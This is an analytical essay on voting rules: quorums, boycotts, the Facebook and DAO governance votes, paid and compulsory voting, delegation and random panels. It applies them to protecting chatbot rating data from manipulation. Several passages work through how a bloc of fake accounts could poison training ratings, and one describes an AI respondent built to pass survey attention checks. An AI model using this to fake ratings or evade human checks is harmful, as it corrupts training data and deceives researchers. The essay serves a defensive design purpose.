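In the no-show paradox, people help the side they oppose by turning up to vote against it. Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn described it in 1983. *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox* (Moulin, 1988) showed that it can also occur under rules that always elect a candidate who would beat each rival one-on-one.

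A simple majority vote between two options avoids the problem, because an extra vote against a proposal can never help it pass. *The voter who wasn't there* (Corte-Real and Pereira, 2002) traces the problem in yes-or-no votes to quorum conditions. It also proves that when people may abstain, no voting rule can guarantee a representative outcome without restrictive assumptions about preferences.

In the example, a boycott makes the proposal harder to pass as long as there are fewer than 100,000 opponents. If they all stay home, supporters must fill the whole quorum themselves, whereas if they vote, supporters only have to outnumber them and fill the rest of the quorum.

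A boycott can backfire when opponents are the larger side. Suppose 150,000 people would vote against the proposal, while its supporters and the bloc have 110,000 votes between them. The proposal fails if the opponents vote, but it passes by 110,000 to nil if they stay at home because they expect turnout to fall short of the quorum.

### What the models predict

*Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010) models a referendum as a contest between two campaigns. Each decides how much to spend on bringing its supporters to the polls, without knowing exactly how many supporters it has. The table gives the paper's worked example, in which winning is worth 4 units to either campaign.

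| Participation quorum | Spending against reform | Spending for reform | Expected turnout | Chance that reform passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 16% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0 | 0.96 | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 0 | 1.19 | 35% | 43% |
| Above 49% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With a quorum of 25% or 40%, the campaign against reform does best to spend nothing and hope that turnout falls short. Half of the electorate would vote without a quorum, but a 40% quorum lowers expected turnout to 35%. Herrera and Mattozzi call this the quorum paradox. They calculate that an organiser who wants 40% turnout without triggering the paradox should set the quorum at about 12%.

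The 25% quorum makes reform more likely to pass than no quorum, because the reform's opponents have stopped campaigning and the reformers can often reach 25% by themselves. So a quorum does not always favour the status quo, although organisers usually adopt one to protect it. The prediction that nobody votes when the quorum exceeds 49% is less realistic, because the model assumes that people vote only if a campaign mobilises them.

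Maniquet and Morelli (2013), in *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums*, modelled individual voters instead of campaigns. They found that under a participation quorum, a minority can block a reform by staying at home, and a majority that stays at home can let through a reform it opposes, as in the example with 150,000 opponents. An approval quorum removes the reason for both boycotts, because voting against a reform can never help it pass.

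The two models differ on how much the choice of quorum matters. In an earlier version of their paper, Herrera and Mattozzi concluded that the two quorums always lead to the same results. Under either quorum, a campaign can save its money if it expects the reform to fall short. Maniquet and Morelli accept that the difference disappears when campaigns determine who votes. The choice of quorum should therefore matter more where people decide for themselves whether to take part, as most people who rate chatbots probably do.

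Maniquet and Morelli also set both quorums at the same number, which makes the approval quorum harder to meet. *Approval vs. Participation Quorums* (Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko, 2023) compared quorums of equal strictness and still found stable outcomes in which supporters of the status quo deliberately abstain.

### Evidence from real and experimental votes

*Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout* (Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, 2010) examined every referendum in European Union countries from 1970 to 2007. Participation quorums raised abstention by more than 10 percentage points, but the study found no such effect for approval quorums. Countries choose their own rules, so part of the gap could reflect other differences between them.

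There is a more direct sign of the no-show problem in Oregon, which from 1997 required 50% turnout for local votes on property taxes. Herrera and Mattozzi cite a count of 1,117 measures, of which 141 failed because of the quorum. Half of those 141 would have passed if enough extra people had turned out to meet the quorum, even if they had all voted no. The opponents' absence defeated these measures, though the count doesn't show how many stayed away on purpose.

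An experiment can rule out differences between countries as an explanation. In the laboratory, Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2015) found that both quorums reduced turnout and encouraged boycotts, and that the participation quorum had a larger effect. They later repeated the test with a reward for voting, to represent people who vote out of duty.

In that second experiment, Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (*What are the best quorum rules?*, 2019) divided 216 students at Heidelberg University into groups of nine. Each group voted 48 times. In every round, the software assigned each student to support either change or the status quo. The students then stated how much they would pay to vote, from 0 to 100 points. Each member of the winning side received 425 points, and anyone who voted received 25 more.

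The researchers compared simple majority rule with a participation quorum of four votes and an approval quorum of three. They also tested a rejection quorum, under which four votes against change preserve the status quo even if more people vote for change. They used the students' choices to calculate how often the smaller side would win.

| Members for and against change | No quorum | Participation | Approval | Rejection |
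|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for, 6 against | 11% | 16% | 7% | 4% |
| 4 for, 5 against | 34% | 39% | 30% | 19% |
| 5 for, 4 against | 34% | 38% | 38% | 52% |
| 6 for, 3 against | 11% | 22% | 15% | 20% |

The participation quorum helped the minority in all four cases. It discouraged supporters of the status quo from voting, and it was the only rule that significantly increased outright boycotts. The approval quorum hardly changed who voted and gave the status quo a small advantage in every case. Each group had nine members and a single vote often mattered, so the percentages are weak evidence about a website with a million users. The direction of the effect is better evidence because it agrees with the referendum data.

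The rejection quorum gave opponents a reason to vote. In the electorate of a million, a rejection quorum of 3% would let the 30,000 honest opponents defeat the proposal however many fake votes the bloc added in favour. The same quorum would also let anyone with 30,000 fake accounts block every proposal.

### Boycotts in Italy

International IDEA's *Quorum requirements for a referendum to be valid* reproduces Article 75 of Italy's constitution, under which a vote to repeal a law counts only if a majority of eligible voters take part. In April 1999, almost 92% of valid votes supported a change to the electoral law, but turnout was 49.6%, about 207,000 voters short, so the change failed. If another 207,000 people had voted no, it would have passed by roughly 21 million votes to 2 million.

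In 2005 Catholic bishops and the Vatican encouraged Italians to abstain from four votes on fertility treatment and embryo research. Maniquet and Morelli call this the clearest case of strategic abstention in Italy. Turnout was about a quarter, and between 78% and 89% of those who voted wanted to relax the law.

Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, opposed five referendums on labour law and citizenship in June 2025. Shelton (2025) reports in *Italy* that Meloni went to a polling station in Rome, said she would not vote, and urged her supporters to boycott the ballot. Turnout was only 30%. The proposals won between 65% and 88% of the vote, but all failed because turnout was too low.

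When turnout is 30%, nobody can tell how many of the other 70% were boycotting and how many would have stayed at home anyway. A boycott works so well because it adds the apathetic to the opponents' side. Suppose 60% of an electorate would normally vote, with 49% in favour of a proposal and 11% against. If the opponents stay at home, turnout falls to 49% and a 50% quorum voids the result. If most of the people who never vote would also have accepted the proposal, 11% of the electorate has captured the decision by not voting.

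Boycotts fail when there are enough supporters to meet the quorum on their own. In 2011 turnout reached 57% in votes on water services, nuclear power and criminal procedure, and about 95% of valid votes supported repeal. Supporters made up roughly 54% of the electorate, so repeal would have passed even if everyone else had voted against it.

Constitutional referendums in Italy have no quorum (University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *The results of the confirmatory Constitutional Referendum on Justice*, 2026), so when Italians voted on a judicial reform in March 2026, its opponents had to vote to defeat it. Turnout was 56%, and about 53% voted no. Turnout was higher than in the 2025 referendums, but the subject was also different, so the lack of a quorum may explain only part of the increase.

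### Facebook's vote to end voting

In April 2009 Facebook gave its users a vote on changes to its policies. Any proposed change that drew more than 7,000 comments went to a vote of all users, according to Reason (2012). The result was binding only if more than 30% of active users took part; otherwise, Facebook treated it as advice.

More than 600,000 people took part in the first vote, in 2009, when Facebook had over 200 million users. In ABC News' *Facebook's Terms and the Future*, a company representative said that Facebook would consider lowering the 30% threshold, but it was still in force three years later. When users voted again in June 2012, 297,883 of the 342,632 votes were for keeping the existing policies, according to the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*, but Facebook adopted the new ones.

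That November, Facebook proposed further changes, including an end to the votes. The Daily Dot counted more than 20,000 comments, nearly three times the number that triggered a vote. Polling ran from 3 to 10 December. *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012), Facebook's announcement of the result, reported that 668,872 people had voted and that 589,141 of them, or 88%, wanted to keep the existing policies.

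A binding result would have needed about 300 million votes, nearly 450 times as many as were cast. Turnout was 0.067%, although Schrage said that Facebook had told users about the vote by email and in their news feeds. The company adopted the new policies, which took effect the same day, and users lost their vote on later changes. Participation still had some influence apart from the vote count, since Facebook had clarified some passages on privacy controls and data sharing after reading users' comments.

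Facebook had a reasonable case against letting this vote bind a billion people. The 589,141 opponents made up about one user in 1,700, and a bloc of roughly 510,000 accounts could have reversed their lead. Nobody knows what the other users wanted. But under the quorum rule, low turnout returned the decision to Facebook, which had proposed the changes, instead of keeping the old policies in force.

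An Italian referendum that misses its quorum leaves the existing law in place. At Facebook, a vote that missed its quorum let the new policies through, so opponents had nothing to gain from a boycott, but they still lost. The quorum kept a small group of users from controlling the policy, but it left control with the company's managers, an even smaller group.

After a void vote, the decision can also pass to elected politicians. Portuguese referendums on legalising abortion missed their quorum in 1998 and February 2007, and parliament legalised abortion that July. Portuguese voters could at least vote out their members of parliament afterwards, but Facebook's users had no such power over its managers.

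### Thresholds that change with turnout

A fixed quorum treats 99,999 votes as worthless and 100,000 as enough. An adaptive quorum instead demands more agreement when fewer people vote. The blockchain network Polkadot used such a rule for public proposals in its first voting system. A proposal passed if

votes against / √turnout < votes in favour / √electorate

where turnout is the number of votes cast. At full turnout this is a simple majority. At 5% turnout a proposal needs about 82% support, and at 1% it needs about 91%.

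In the electorate of a million, 50,000 honest voters could therefore pass a popular proposal that either 10% quorum would block. When 20,000 support a proposal and 30,000 oppose it, a bloc would need to add about 67,500 votes to pass it, compared with just over 10,000 under simple majority rule. The no-show problem also disappears, because each vote against raises the number needed in favour.

The rule leaves unwatched votes open to attack, because a single vote in favour passes a proposal that no one opposes. It would not have protected Synthetify, where members ignored the attacker's proposals for months. An organiser can add a low approval quorum, but that brings back some of the difficulty of passing honest proposals. The rule also helps small blocs prevent change. At 5% turnout, 10,000 opponents can defeat 40,000 supporters.

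### Extending a vote

Some DAOs adjust the voting period rather than the quorum threshold. Pahari and colleagues report that Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. This works against a bloc that hides its strength until the last minute, as the Compound group did in 2024.

Suppose a bloc in an electorate of a million adds 80,000 votes just before the deadline and meets the 10% approval quorum. The proposal then leads by 100,000 to 30,000. If 60% of the electorate is opposed, 570,000 opponents haven't voted yet, and about one in eight of them would have to vote during a two-day extension to defeat the proposal.

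A bloc can avoid triggering the extension if the proposal meets its quorum early. If the participation quorum were 5%, the 50,000 honest votes would meet it on their own, and the bloc could still add its 10,001 votes in the last minute. Extending the vote whenever the leading side changes late would close this gap, though either side could then use late votes to delay a decision. Lido's rule that only objections count on the final day gives opponents time in both situations, but supporters of an honest proposal cannot answer a late wave of fake objections.

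### Approval by silence

For some decisions, Lido and Frax also use what Pahari and colleagues call reactive referendums, in which a proposal passes unless enough people vote against it. This lets an organisation carry out routine business even when almost nobody votes. Opponents also have no reason to boycott, because only votes against a proposal can stop it.

Proposals then pass when members stay silent, which favours whoever can make them. With an objection threshold of 5%, or 50,000 votes in an electorate of a million, the 30,000 opponents in the example could not stop the change, and the bloc would need no votes. Pahari and colleagues warn of a slower attack in which someone repeatedly submits harmful proposals until members are too tired to check them, so only an approved authority can start such a vote. This makes the system safer against outsiders but dependent on the people with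 the right to propose.

Facebook's rule worked in much the same way. The company's proposals took effect unless more than 30% of users voted and most voters objected. A far lower threshold would have given users real power, but it would also have let a modest number of fake accounts veto any change.

### A minimum number of raters

Chatbot ratings have no closing date and usually no single proposal to accept or reject. The nearest equivalent to a quorum would be requiring a minimum number of independent raters on each subject before a company trains a model on their ratings. Arena waits for 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and a Community Note effectively needs about ten ratings before it can appear.

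A minimum number of raters per subject would mainly exclude the subjects that are easiest to capture, which are also the ones the company has the least feedback on. Suppose people submit a million ratings, with 900,000 on 1,000 popular subjects and about one each on the other 99,000, and no one rates the same subject twice. If the company requires ten raters, it keeps about 90% of the ratings but gets feedback on only 1% of the subjects. A minimum of three would add about 8,000 of the rarer subjects if the ratings fell on them at random, but an attacker would then need only three accounts.

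The losses would be uneven, because people who write in languages with few speakers or ask about unusual illnesses would be among the least likely to meet a minimum for participation, however accurate their ratings were. The model would keep learning from people who ask popular questions, and the gap in answer quality between the two groups might grow.

A minimum that counts every rating would also recreate the no-show problem. Suppose seven fake accounts approve of a wrong answer about Finnish inheritance law and three honest users dislike it. The ten ratings meet a minimum of ten, so the company trains on a result of 7 to 3 in favour. If the honest users had not rated the answer, the company would have ignored the other seven ratings. Users can't see the counts, so they are unlikely to withhold ratings for this reason, but their dislikes would still help the attacker.

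The company can avoid this by requiring ten favourable ratings before it rewards an answer. The attacker then needs ten accounts whatever the critics do, just as under an approval quorum. If an account costs $1, as in the earlier website-ranking example, the attack costs $10. The minimum therefore offers little protection without identity checks, and even these cannot show that ten real people formed their opinions independently.

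Until a subject has enough raters to meet the quorum, the model keeps its existing behaviour, which may be what users are complaining about. A company could require many raters before it rewards an answer but still have a person investigate after a single complaint.

A company can also reach a minimum by combining related subjects. If it pools 100 rare legal topics with one rating each, ten malicious ratings have less effect on the average. But if 95 of the 100 ratings are positive, the average looks good even when one of the five complaints is a correct report that the chatbot is citing a repealed Finnish law.

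## Do payment, compulsion or delegation bring in enough honest participants?

A quorum sets a target for participation but gives nobody a reason to take part. Organisers can also pay people to vote, require them to vote, or let them delegate their votes. These measures make an attack harder only if they widen the honest majority's lead. New voters who click at random barely change that lead.

Suppose an incentive brings in extra voters who make up a fraction e of the electorate. They hold the same mix of opinions as everyone else, but a share c of them answer at random. The random votes split roughly evenly, so a bloc must add A votes, where

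A > (2s − 1)(t + (1 − c)e)N

In the electorate of a million where 60% oppose a proposal and 5% vote, a bloc needs just over 10,000 votes to pass it. Suppose the organiser pays another 150,000 people to vote. If they all vote honestly, the bloc needs just over 40,000. If 80% of them click at random, it needs just over 16,000. If all of them click at random, it needs about 10,000 again, give or take a few hundred votes due to chance.

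Careless votes can also undo the protection a quorum provides. With a quorum of 100,000, the bloc needed 50,000 votes if the quorum counted every vote and 80,000 if it counted only votes in favour. Adding 150,000 random votes, about 75,000 of them in favour, helps meet either quorum, so the bloc then needs only about 10,000 votes under either rule.

Random clicks do more damage when there are few ratings. If 6 of 10 honest raters dislike an answer and 30 other people rate it at random, the answer gets majority approval 29% of the time and ties another 14% of the time. Payment can also fund an attack. If an organiser pays $2 a vote and a fake account costs $1, someone who casts 10,000 fake votes makes $10,000 in profit.

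### Paying voters and delegates in DAOs

The Arbitrum DAO, which governs a blockchain network, began paying some of its delegates in 2024. Between May and October 2025 it spent $402,080 on an average of 26 delegates a month, according to the programme's own *DIP v1.7 Final Report*. The table shows participation in binding votes.

| Period | Average votes cast per proposal | Average tokens behind them |
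|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 32,565 | 171 million |
| 2024 | 7,875 | 166 million |
| January–October 2025 | 3,658 | 211 million |

Far fewer voters now take part, but together they cast more tokens. The programme credits the payments with this rise, because the number of tokens cast was falling in early 2024 and recovered after the payments began. But the programme had no comparison group, and the number of binding votes fell from 41 in 2024 to 17 in the first ten months of 2025, which left delegates with less to read.

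In August 2025 the programme raised the minimum for voting payments from 50,000 tokens to 500,000. Monthly spending fell by 42%, and large delegates' participation in votes rose from 85% to 99%. For each dollar, the programme got 3,958 votes from large delegates and 61 from small ones. Yet the small delegates, about a fifth of those it paid, earned almost half the points it awarded for feedback and other work. A scheme that buys as many votes per dollar as possible will therefore favour people who already have power, at the expense of people who examine proposals. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) similarly warns that badly designed payments can entrench incumbents and reward whatever is easy to measure.

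The programme bars payments to platforms that sell votes, but one of them, LobbyFi, is among Arbitrum's largest delegates, with 12.7 million tokens. The other large delegates who usually vote hold 212.2 million together, just short of the 215.4 million quorum for constitutional changes. To reach that quorum, Arbitrum must attract delegates who vote less reliably or depend on votes that anyone can buy.

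A group of DAOs on the Internet Computer, another blockchain network, rewards members for voting. Okutan, Schmid and Pignolet (2025), in *Democracy for DAOs*, studied over 3,000 proposals in 14 of them and found average participation of 64%. That looks far better than the 5% in the DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues surveyed, but the 5% is a share of all tokens, while the 64% counts only tokens that members had locked up in order to vote. (One of the three researchers works at DFINITY, which develops the Internet Computer.)

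Members of these DAOs can also set their votes to follow other members automatically. Participation was typically lower on critical proposals, probably because automatic following takes more effort to set up for those proposals. Much of the 64% may therefore be automatic. Almost 97% of the voting power cast was in favour. The average decision took 27 hours, so a member would have about a day to warn others about a harmful proposal.

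Leaving representatives unpaid also biases who takes part. The Cardano blockchain does not pay its representatives, and *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) argues that this deters capable people who cannot afford to work for nothing. Those who remain active tend to be large token holders or employees of interested companies. ENS has designed a 90-day pilot that pays both active delegates and the token holders who choose them, with a cap on each payment. This gives holders a reason to leave inactive delegates, but they can collect the money without checking whether the new delegate shares their views.

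### Paid panels and AI-written answers

People paid to judge chatbot answers can ask another chatbot to do it. Cox reported that OpenAI has dismissed contractors for doing this. The best measurements of how often it happens come from paid surveys.

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to 712,930 submissions they had made as workers on Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a task at least once, but only 1% of the submissions involved it, and that share did not rise between December 2022 and February 2026. 21 workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions. The researchers could not see the use of other chatbots, so they may have missed some AI use, although weekly ChatGPT users probably rely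 on AI more than the average worker does.

Cheating carried almost no penalty. Customers paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and came with instructions banning AI. About half of the assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer, which Prolific's AI detector does not check. Judging which of two chatbot answers is better is also a choice, so the detector would not check that either.

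The recruitment platform makes a large difference. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran the same short survey on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk and looked for signs of AI use, such as repeated copying and pasting. They suspected 8% of the Prolific participants of using AI, compared with 84% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, so the 8% is four people, but the gap is too wide to be explained by chance.

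Another study, which Prolific funded, gives lower figures. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as AI-generated, but 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific's detector had correctly sorted 125 surveys that AI completed and 124 that people completed. It may miss people who get AI help with a single answer, whom Xu and Malkin tried to count.

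Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed what an attacker could do by building an AI respondent that gives coherent, humanlike answers. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, according to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026). Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that the case for a serious threat is overstated and mixes up separate risks. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot test Prolific's detector. The two sides disagree mainly about how common AI respondents are, but even if they are rare today, a bloc could still use them for a single vote.

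AI-written answers may be worse than random ones, because copies of the same chatbot tend to give similar answers. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the written answers of suspected AI users were more alike than other people's. If 30 of 100 raters paste their questions into the same chatbot, its answer is counted 30 times, as if the raters had formed a bloc. The formula above would treat those 30 votes as harmless noise.

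### What identity checks can stop

An identity check can stop one person from collecting payment under many names. Xu and Malkin found that 41% of their Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Some of these could be different people sharing a network. But if one operator controlled them all, fakes would make up more than a third of the participants, which is the limit for even the milder safety guarantee.

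Tests that check whether a participant is human also still work to some extent. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check that AI agents passed only 17% of the time. But the workers Sehgal and colleagues observed were real people, so neither kind of check would have caught them. Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking each worker's quality across many tasks, since a few workers do most of the cheating.

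Making it harder to use AI does not make people answer carefully. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for participants on Mechanical Turk, 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and at least 27% may still have used AI.

### Paying people to agree

Organisers usually can't check an opinion against the truth, so some reward raters whose answers match other people's. X applies a similar test to unpaid volunteers, ignoring those whose ratings too often differ from the final verdicts on notes.

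*Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) models representatives who must decide whether a proposal is good and who care only about their pay. Studying the proposal takes effort and makes a correct judgement more likely. If pay does not depend on how they vote, they have no reason to vote as they believe. Paying only the winning side gives them a reason, as long as the others vote honestly too, because a representative's own judgement is then the best evidence of how the others will vote. Under some conditions, this payment rule also makes them study harder.

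But the representatives would earn the same money if they all approved everything without reading it, and the theory does not predict which will happen. Beccuti and Schneider also prove that when one answer seems more likely from the start, no payment rule can make honest voting the best-paid choice in every situation. Suppose nine raters assume that a chatbot's answer on Finnish inheritance law is right, while a tenth has checked and found that the law no longer exists. If raters are paid for agreeing, the tenth loses the payment by telling the truth.

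A bloc can exploit this just by looking as if it will win. Suppose 30 of 100 raters belong to a bloc that approves a bad answer, while 56 of the 70 honest raters dislike it. The bloc loses by 44 to 56. If seven of the honest critics expect the bloc to win and switch sides to get paid, the bloc wins by 51 to 49, and the organiser pays its members for their votes. The model leaves out this danger by assuming that nobody cares about the outcome.

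Spreading a fixed budget over more people can also make the result worse. Suppose a question has two possible answers that seem equally likely, and the budget buys enough study to raise raters' accuracy by 90 percentage points in total. If three raters share it equally, each goes from 50% to 80% accuracy, and their majority is right about 90% of the time. If 101 raters share it, each is about 51% accurate and the majority is right only about 57% of the time. Beccuti and Schneider prove that the majority's advantage over guessing disappears as a committee of equals grows. An organiser can avoid the problem by paying a few people properly, but a bloc then has fewer people to win over.

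### Making people vote

Compulsory voting raises turnout more reliably than payment has in DAOs. Australia fines people who miss a national election without a good reason. Turnout rose from about 59% in 1922 to 91% in 1925, the first national election under the rule, and has stayed near or above 90%. In the electorate of a million with 60% opposed, 90% turnout would raise the number of votes a bloc needs from 10,000 to 180,000. Even if a tenth of the voters chose at random, the bloc would need 162,000.

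About 5% of ballots in recent elections to Australia's lower house were invalid, but these do little harm because officials leave them out of the count. Careless valid votes matter more. Amy King and Andrew Leigh (2009) found that Australian candidates gain about one percentage point from appearing first on the ballot, enough to decide a close race. Australia draws the order by lot, so no party can rely on the advantage. In Belgium, Peter Selb and Romain Lachat (2009) found that people who voted only because the law required it chose parties that matched their own views less well than other voters did.

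Compulsory voting's effect on policy varies. Anthony Fowler (2013) compared Australian states that adopted it at different dates and found that it raised turnout by 24 percentage points and the Labor Party's vote share by 7 to 10 points. Pension spending also rose after the national law. This suggests that voluntary voting had underrepresented working-class voters. Mitchell Hoffman, Gianmarco León and María Lombardi (2017) found that compulsion in Austria raised turnout by about 10 points without changing election results or public spending. The people it brought in tended to have little interest in politics and no party loyalty, so their votes may have largely cancelled out, like the random votes in the formula.

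The nearest equivalent to compulsory voting would be a chatbot that requires a rating before each conversation can continue. At Google, where developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, such a rule would have produced 180 times as many ratings. At ten seconds each, they would have taken 100 hours, and many developers would probably have clicked any rating just to continue. People may also favour the answer on the left, as they did when Arena added comparisons to ordinary chats. A company can put the answers in random order, as Australia does with candidates, and offer a "no opinion" button so that people don't have to guess.

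Users could also switch to a chatbot that interrupts them less, which would leave a less representative group behind. And compulsion can't create raters for a rare subject. If 40 people a month ask about Finnish inheritance law, the company can collect ratings from at most 40 people a month.

### When an uninformed voter should abstain

Compelling more honest people to vote may not improve the decision. In *The Swing Voter's Curse* (1996), the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that an uninformed person may do better to abstain, even when voting takes no money or effort.

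Suppose three users vote on whether a chatbot's legal answer is correct. One has checked the law. The other two have not, but think there is a 70% chance that the answer is right. If both abstain, the informed user decides correctly. If one of them instead votes to accept the answer, that vote affects the outcome only when the answer is wrong, because it then ties with the informed user's vote to reject.

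If a fourth person joins who will vote to accept the answer whatever the facts, an uninformed user can help by voting to reject it. This cancels the biased vote and leaves the decision to the person who checked. Uninformed people can therefore defend a vote against a bloc, but they need to know which side it is on and roughly how large it is. Marco Battaglini, Rebecca Morton and Thomas Palfrey (2010) found that uninformed participants in laboratory votes often abstained and tended to vote against a known bias.

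People who vote at random do harm without any such reasoning. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* calls this the "Flooding Danger". If three raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Adding two raters who vote at random lowers that to 82%, and adding 100 lowers it to about 57%. Adding raters who are only slightly more accurate than chance can also make the majority less accurate.

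A company can reduce the damage by weighting raters according to their accuracy. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that when raters judge independently, the best weight for one who is right with probability p is proportional to

ln(p / (1 − p))

A rater who guesses at random gets no weight, and a rater with 80% accuracy gets about three and a half times as much as one with 60%. The company needs questions with known answers to measure accuracy, and an attacker could answer those honestly to gain weight and use it later.

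These arguments apply to questions of fact rather than taste, and they assume that informed people want the group to find the right answer. If the best-informed participants are a company's staff trying to promote its model, uninformed people who abstain let those staff decide the result.

### Delegation in practice

Delegation lets people who don't want to study a question give their votes to someone who will, but in practice it shifts the vulnerability from the absent majority to a few delegates. It seems to solve the problem of the uninformed voter, and in theory it would remove all the harm that abstention does to safety if the delegates were faithful.

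In the electorate of a million, suppose 400,000 of the people who normally abstain delegate their votes to 20 people, who receive 20,000 votes each. Twelve of the delegates oppose the proposal and eight support it, in line with public opinion. The opponents' lead grows from 10,000 votes to 90,000, so an attacker with fake accounts needs nine times as many. But each delegate who changes sides moves the margin by 40,000, so the attacker could also win by bribing three of the opposing delegates. The proposal would also pass if five of those twelve failed to vote.

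Inactive delegates are common. Of Arbitrum's 50 largest delegates, 19 had taken part in fewer than a quarter of past votes, and they held 62 million tokens, almost a fifth of the group's total. Cardano stops counting a representative's votes toward its thresholds after about 100 days without voting. This keeps absent representatives from blocking proposals, but it also lowers the number of votes a bloc needs to pass a proposal.

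*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found that delegation in DAOs increases participation but often concentrates power. At Gitcoin, the ten largest delegates' share of the votes was 19.5 percentage points larger than that of the ten largest direct voters. The difference was negligible in about 40% of the DAOs that allow delegation. Delegation spread power more evenly only at 0x Protocol, which lets token holders divide their votes among several delegates.

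The way people choose delegates probably adds to the concentration. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) notes that websites such as Tally let holders sort delegates by voting power, by number of supporters or at random, but do little to help them find one who shares their views. There can also be fewer independent opinions than delegates. In *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025), delegates affiliated with the investment firm a16z voted against the firm in only one of eleven votes.

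Payment combined with delegation can bring in tokens but leave most of the votes with one intermediary. Curve, Angle and Balancer share their profits with holders who lock up their tokens, for as long as four years at Curve and Angle. Locking deters people who want to buy votes and sell them again, and Pahari and colleagues found no such attack on any DAO that requires it. But many holders want the income without the wait, so they give their tokens to an intermediary that locks them, passes on most of the profits and keeps the votes. One intermediary now holds 53% of the votes at Curve, and different ones hold 57% at Angle and 65% at Balancer.

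Fábrega and colleagues prove that spreading voting power more widely increases the risk of large-scale vote-buying. A small holder whose vote will almost certainly change nothing loses little by selling it, and markets such as LobbyFi let a buyer acquire votes without approaching thousands of people. When power is concentrated, the buyer has fewer people to persuade, but each has more to lose if the organisation fails.

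An AI company could let users delegate their ratings too. A patients' association might rate medical answers for members who never do so themselves, and it could employ someone to check the facts. But a drug company would then have a single organisation to influence, so members would need to see how the association had rated answers and be able to withdraw their delegation.

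## Is a random sample of the public safer than an open vote?

Payment, compulsion and delegation are all ways to bring more people into a vote that anyone can join. An organiser can instead choose the participants at random, a method called sortition. Members of a bloc then cannot take part just by deciding to turn up, as they can in an open vote.

Suppose a bloc of 10,000 people, 1% of an electorate of a million, wants to pass a proposal that 60% of everyone else opposes. If 5% of the others take part in an open vote, they cast 29,700 votes against and 19,800 in favour. The bloc adds its 10,000 votes and wins by 100.

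Now suppose the organiser draws a panel of 100 from the same million people, and everyone drawn agrees to serve. The panel contains one bloc member on average. The chance that it contains exactly k is

C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100 − k)

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 100. By this formula, 37% of panels contain no bloc members at all, and the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 13 million. Even ten would probably lose, because the other 90 members would split about 54 to 36 against them.

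Fake accounts also lose most of their power under random selection. In an earlier example, 50,000 fakes among a million accounts cast most of the votes because so few honest people took part. On a panel of 100 accounts drawn at random, the fakes would hold about five seats if everyone drawn accepted. Fake accounts would hold no seats if the organiser instead drew real people from a population register.

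A random panel can still disagree with the majority of the public by chance. With 60% of the public opposed, about 2% of panels of 100 would back the proposal, with or without the bloc. With 51% opposed, 38% of panels of 100 and about 25% of panels of 1,000 would back it. Random selection is much better at resisting a small bloc than at reflecting the majority on a close question.

### When most people refuse

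Organisers can invite people at random, but they can rarely make them accept. If every member of the bloc accepts and a fraction a of other people do, the bloc's share of the acceptors is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99a)

| Other people who accept | Bloc's share of acceptors |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 2% | 34% |

At a 5% acceptance rate, a panel of 100 drawn from those who accept has 17 bloc members on average and a 98% chance of having at least ten. It splits about 50–50 on the proposal, as the open vote did, because honest people who refuse an invitation have no more effect on the result than those who don't vote. Sending more invitations does not help, since it brings in bloc members and other people in the same proportions.

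Real acceptance rates are near the bottom of the table. Citizens' assemblies are panels of randomly invited people who hear evidence, discuss a public question and make recommendations. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that typically only 2% to 5% of the people contacted are willing to serve. For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, the Sortition Foundation wrote to 30,000 random households, reaching about 60,000 eligible people, and 1,715 of them (2.9%) volunteered for 110 seats. At that rate, a determined 1% of the population who always accepted would have supplied about a quarter of the volunteers.

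Flanigan and colleagues do not describe any such bloc, but the volunteers were far from typical. Older, urban, male, non-white and highly educated people were more likely to accept. People "not at all concerned" about climate change were much less likely to accept. Their share of the population entitled them to six or seven seats, but the pool included only four of them, compared with about 100 if they had volunteered at the average rate.

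### Correcting for refusals

Some groups accept invitations more often than others, so organisers usually set quotas for traits such as age, gender and region, then pick a panel of volunteers that meets them. Quotas for women and for young people do not guarantee enough young women. When Flanigan and colleagues tested the Sortition Foundation's selection method on simulated pools of volunteers, some people were less than half as likely to get a seat as they would have been if everyone had an equal chance, and others were 1.3 times as likely.

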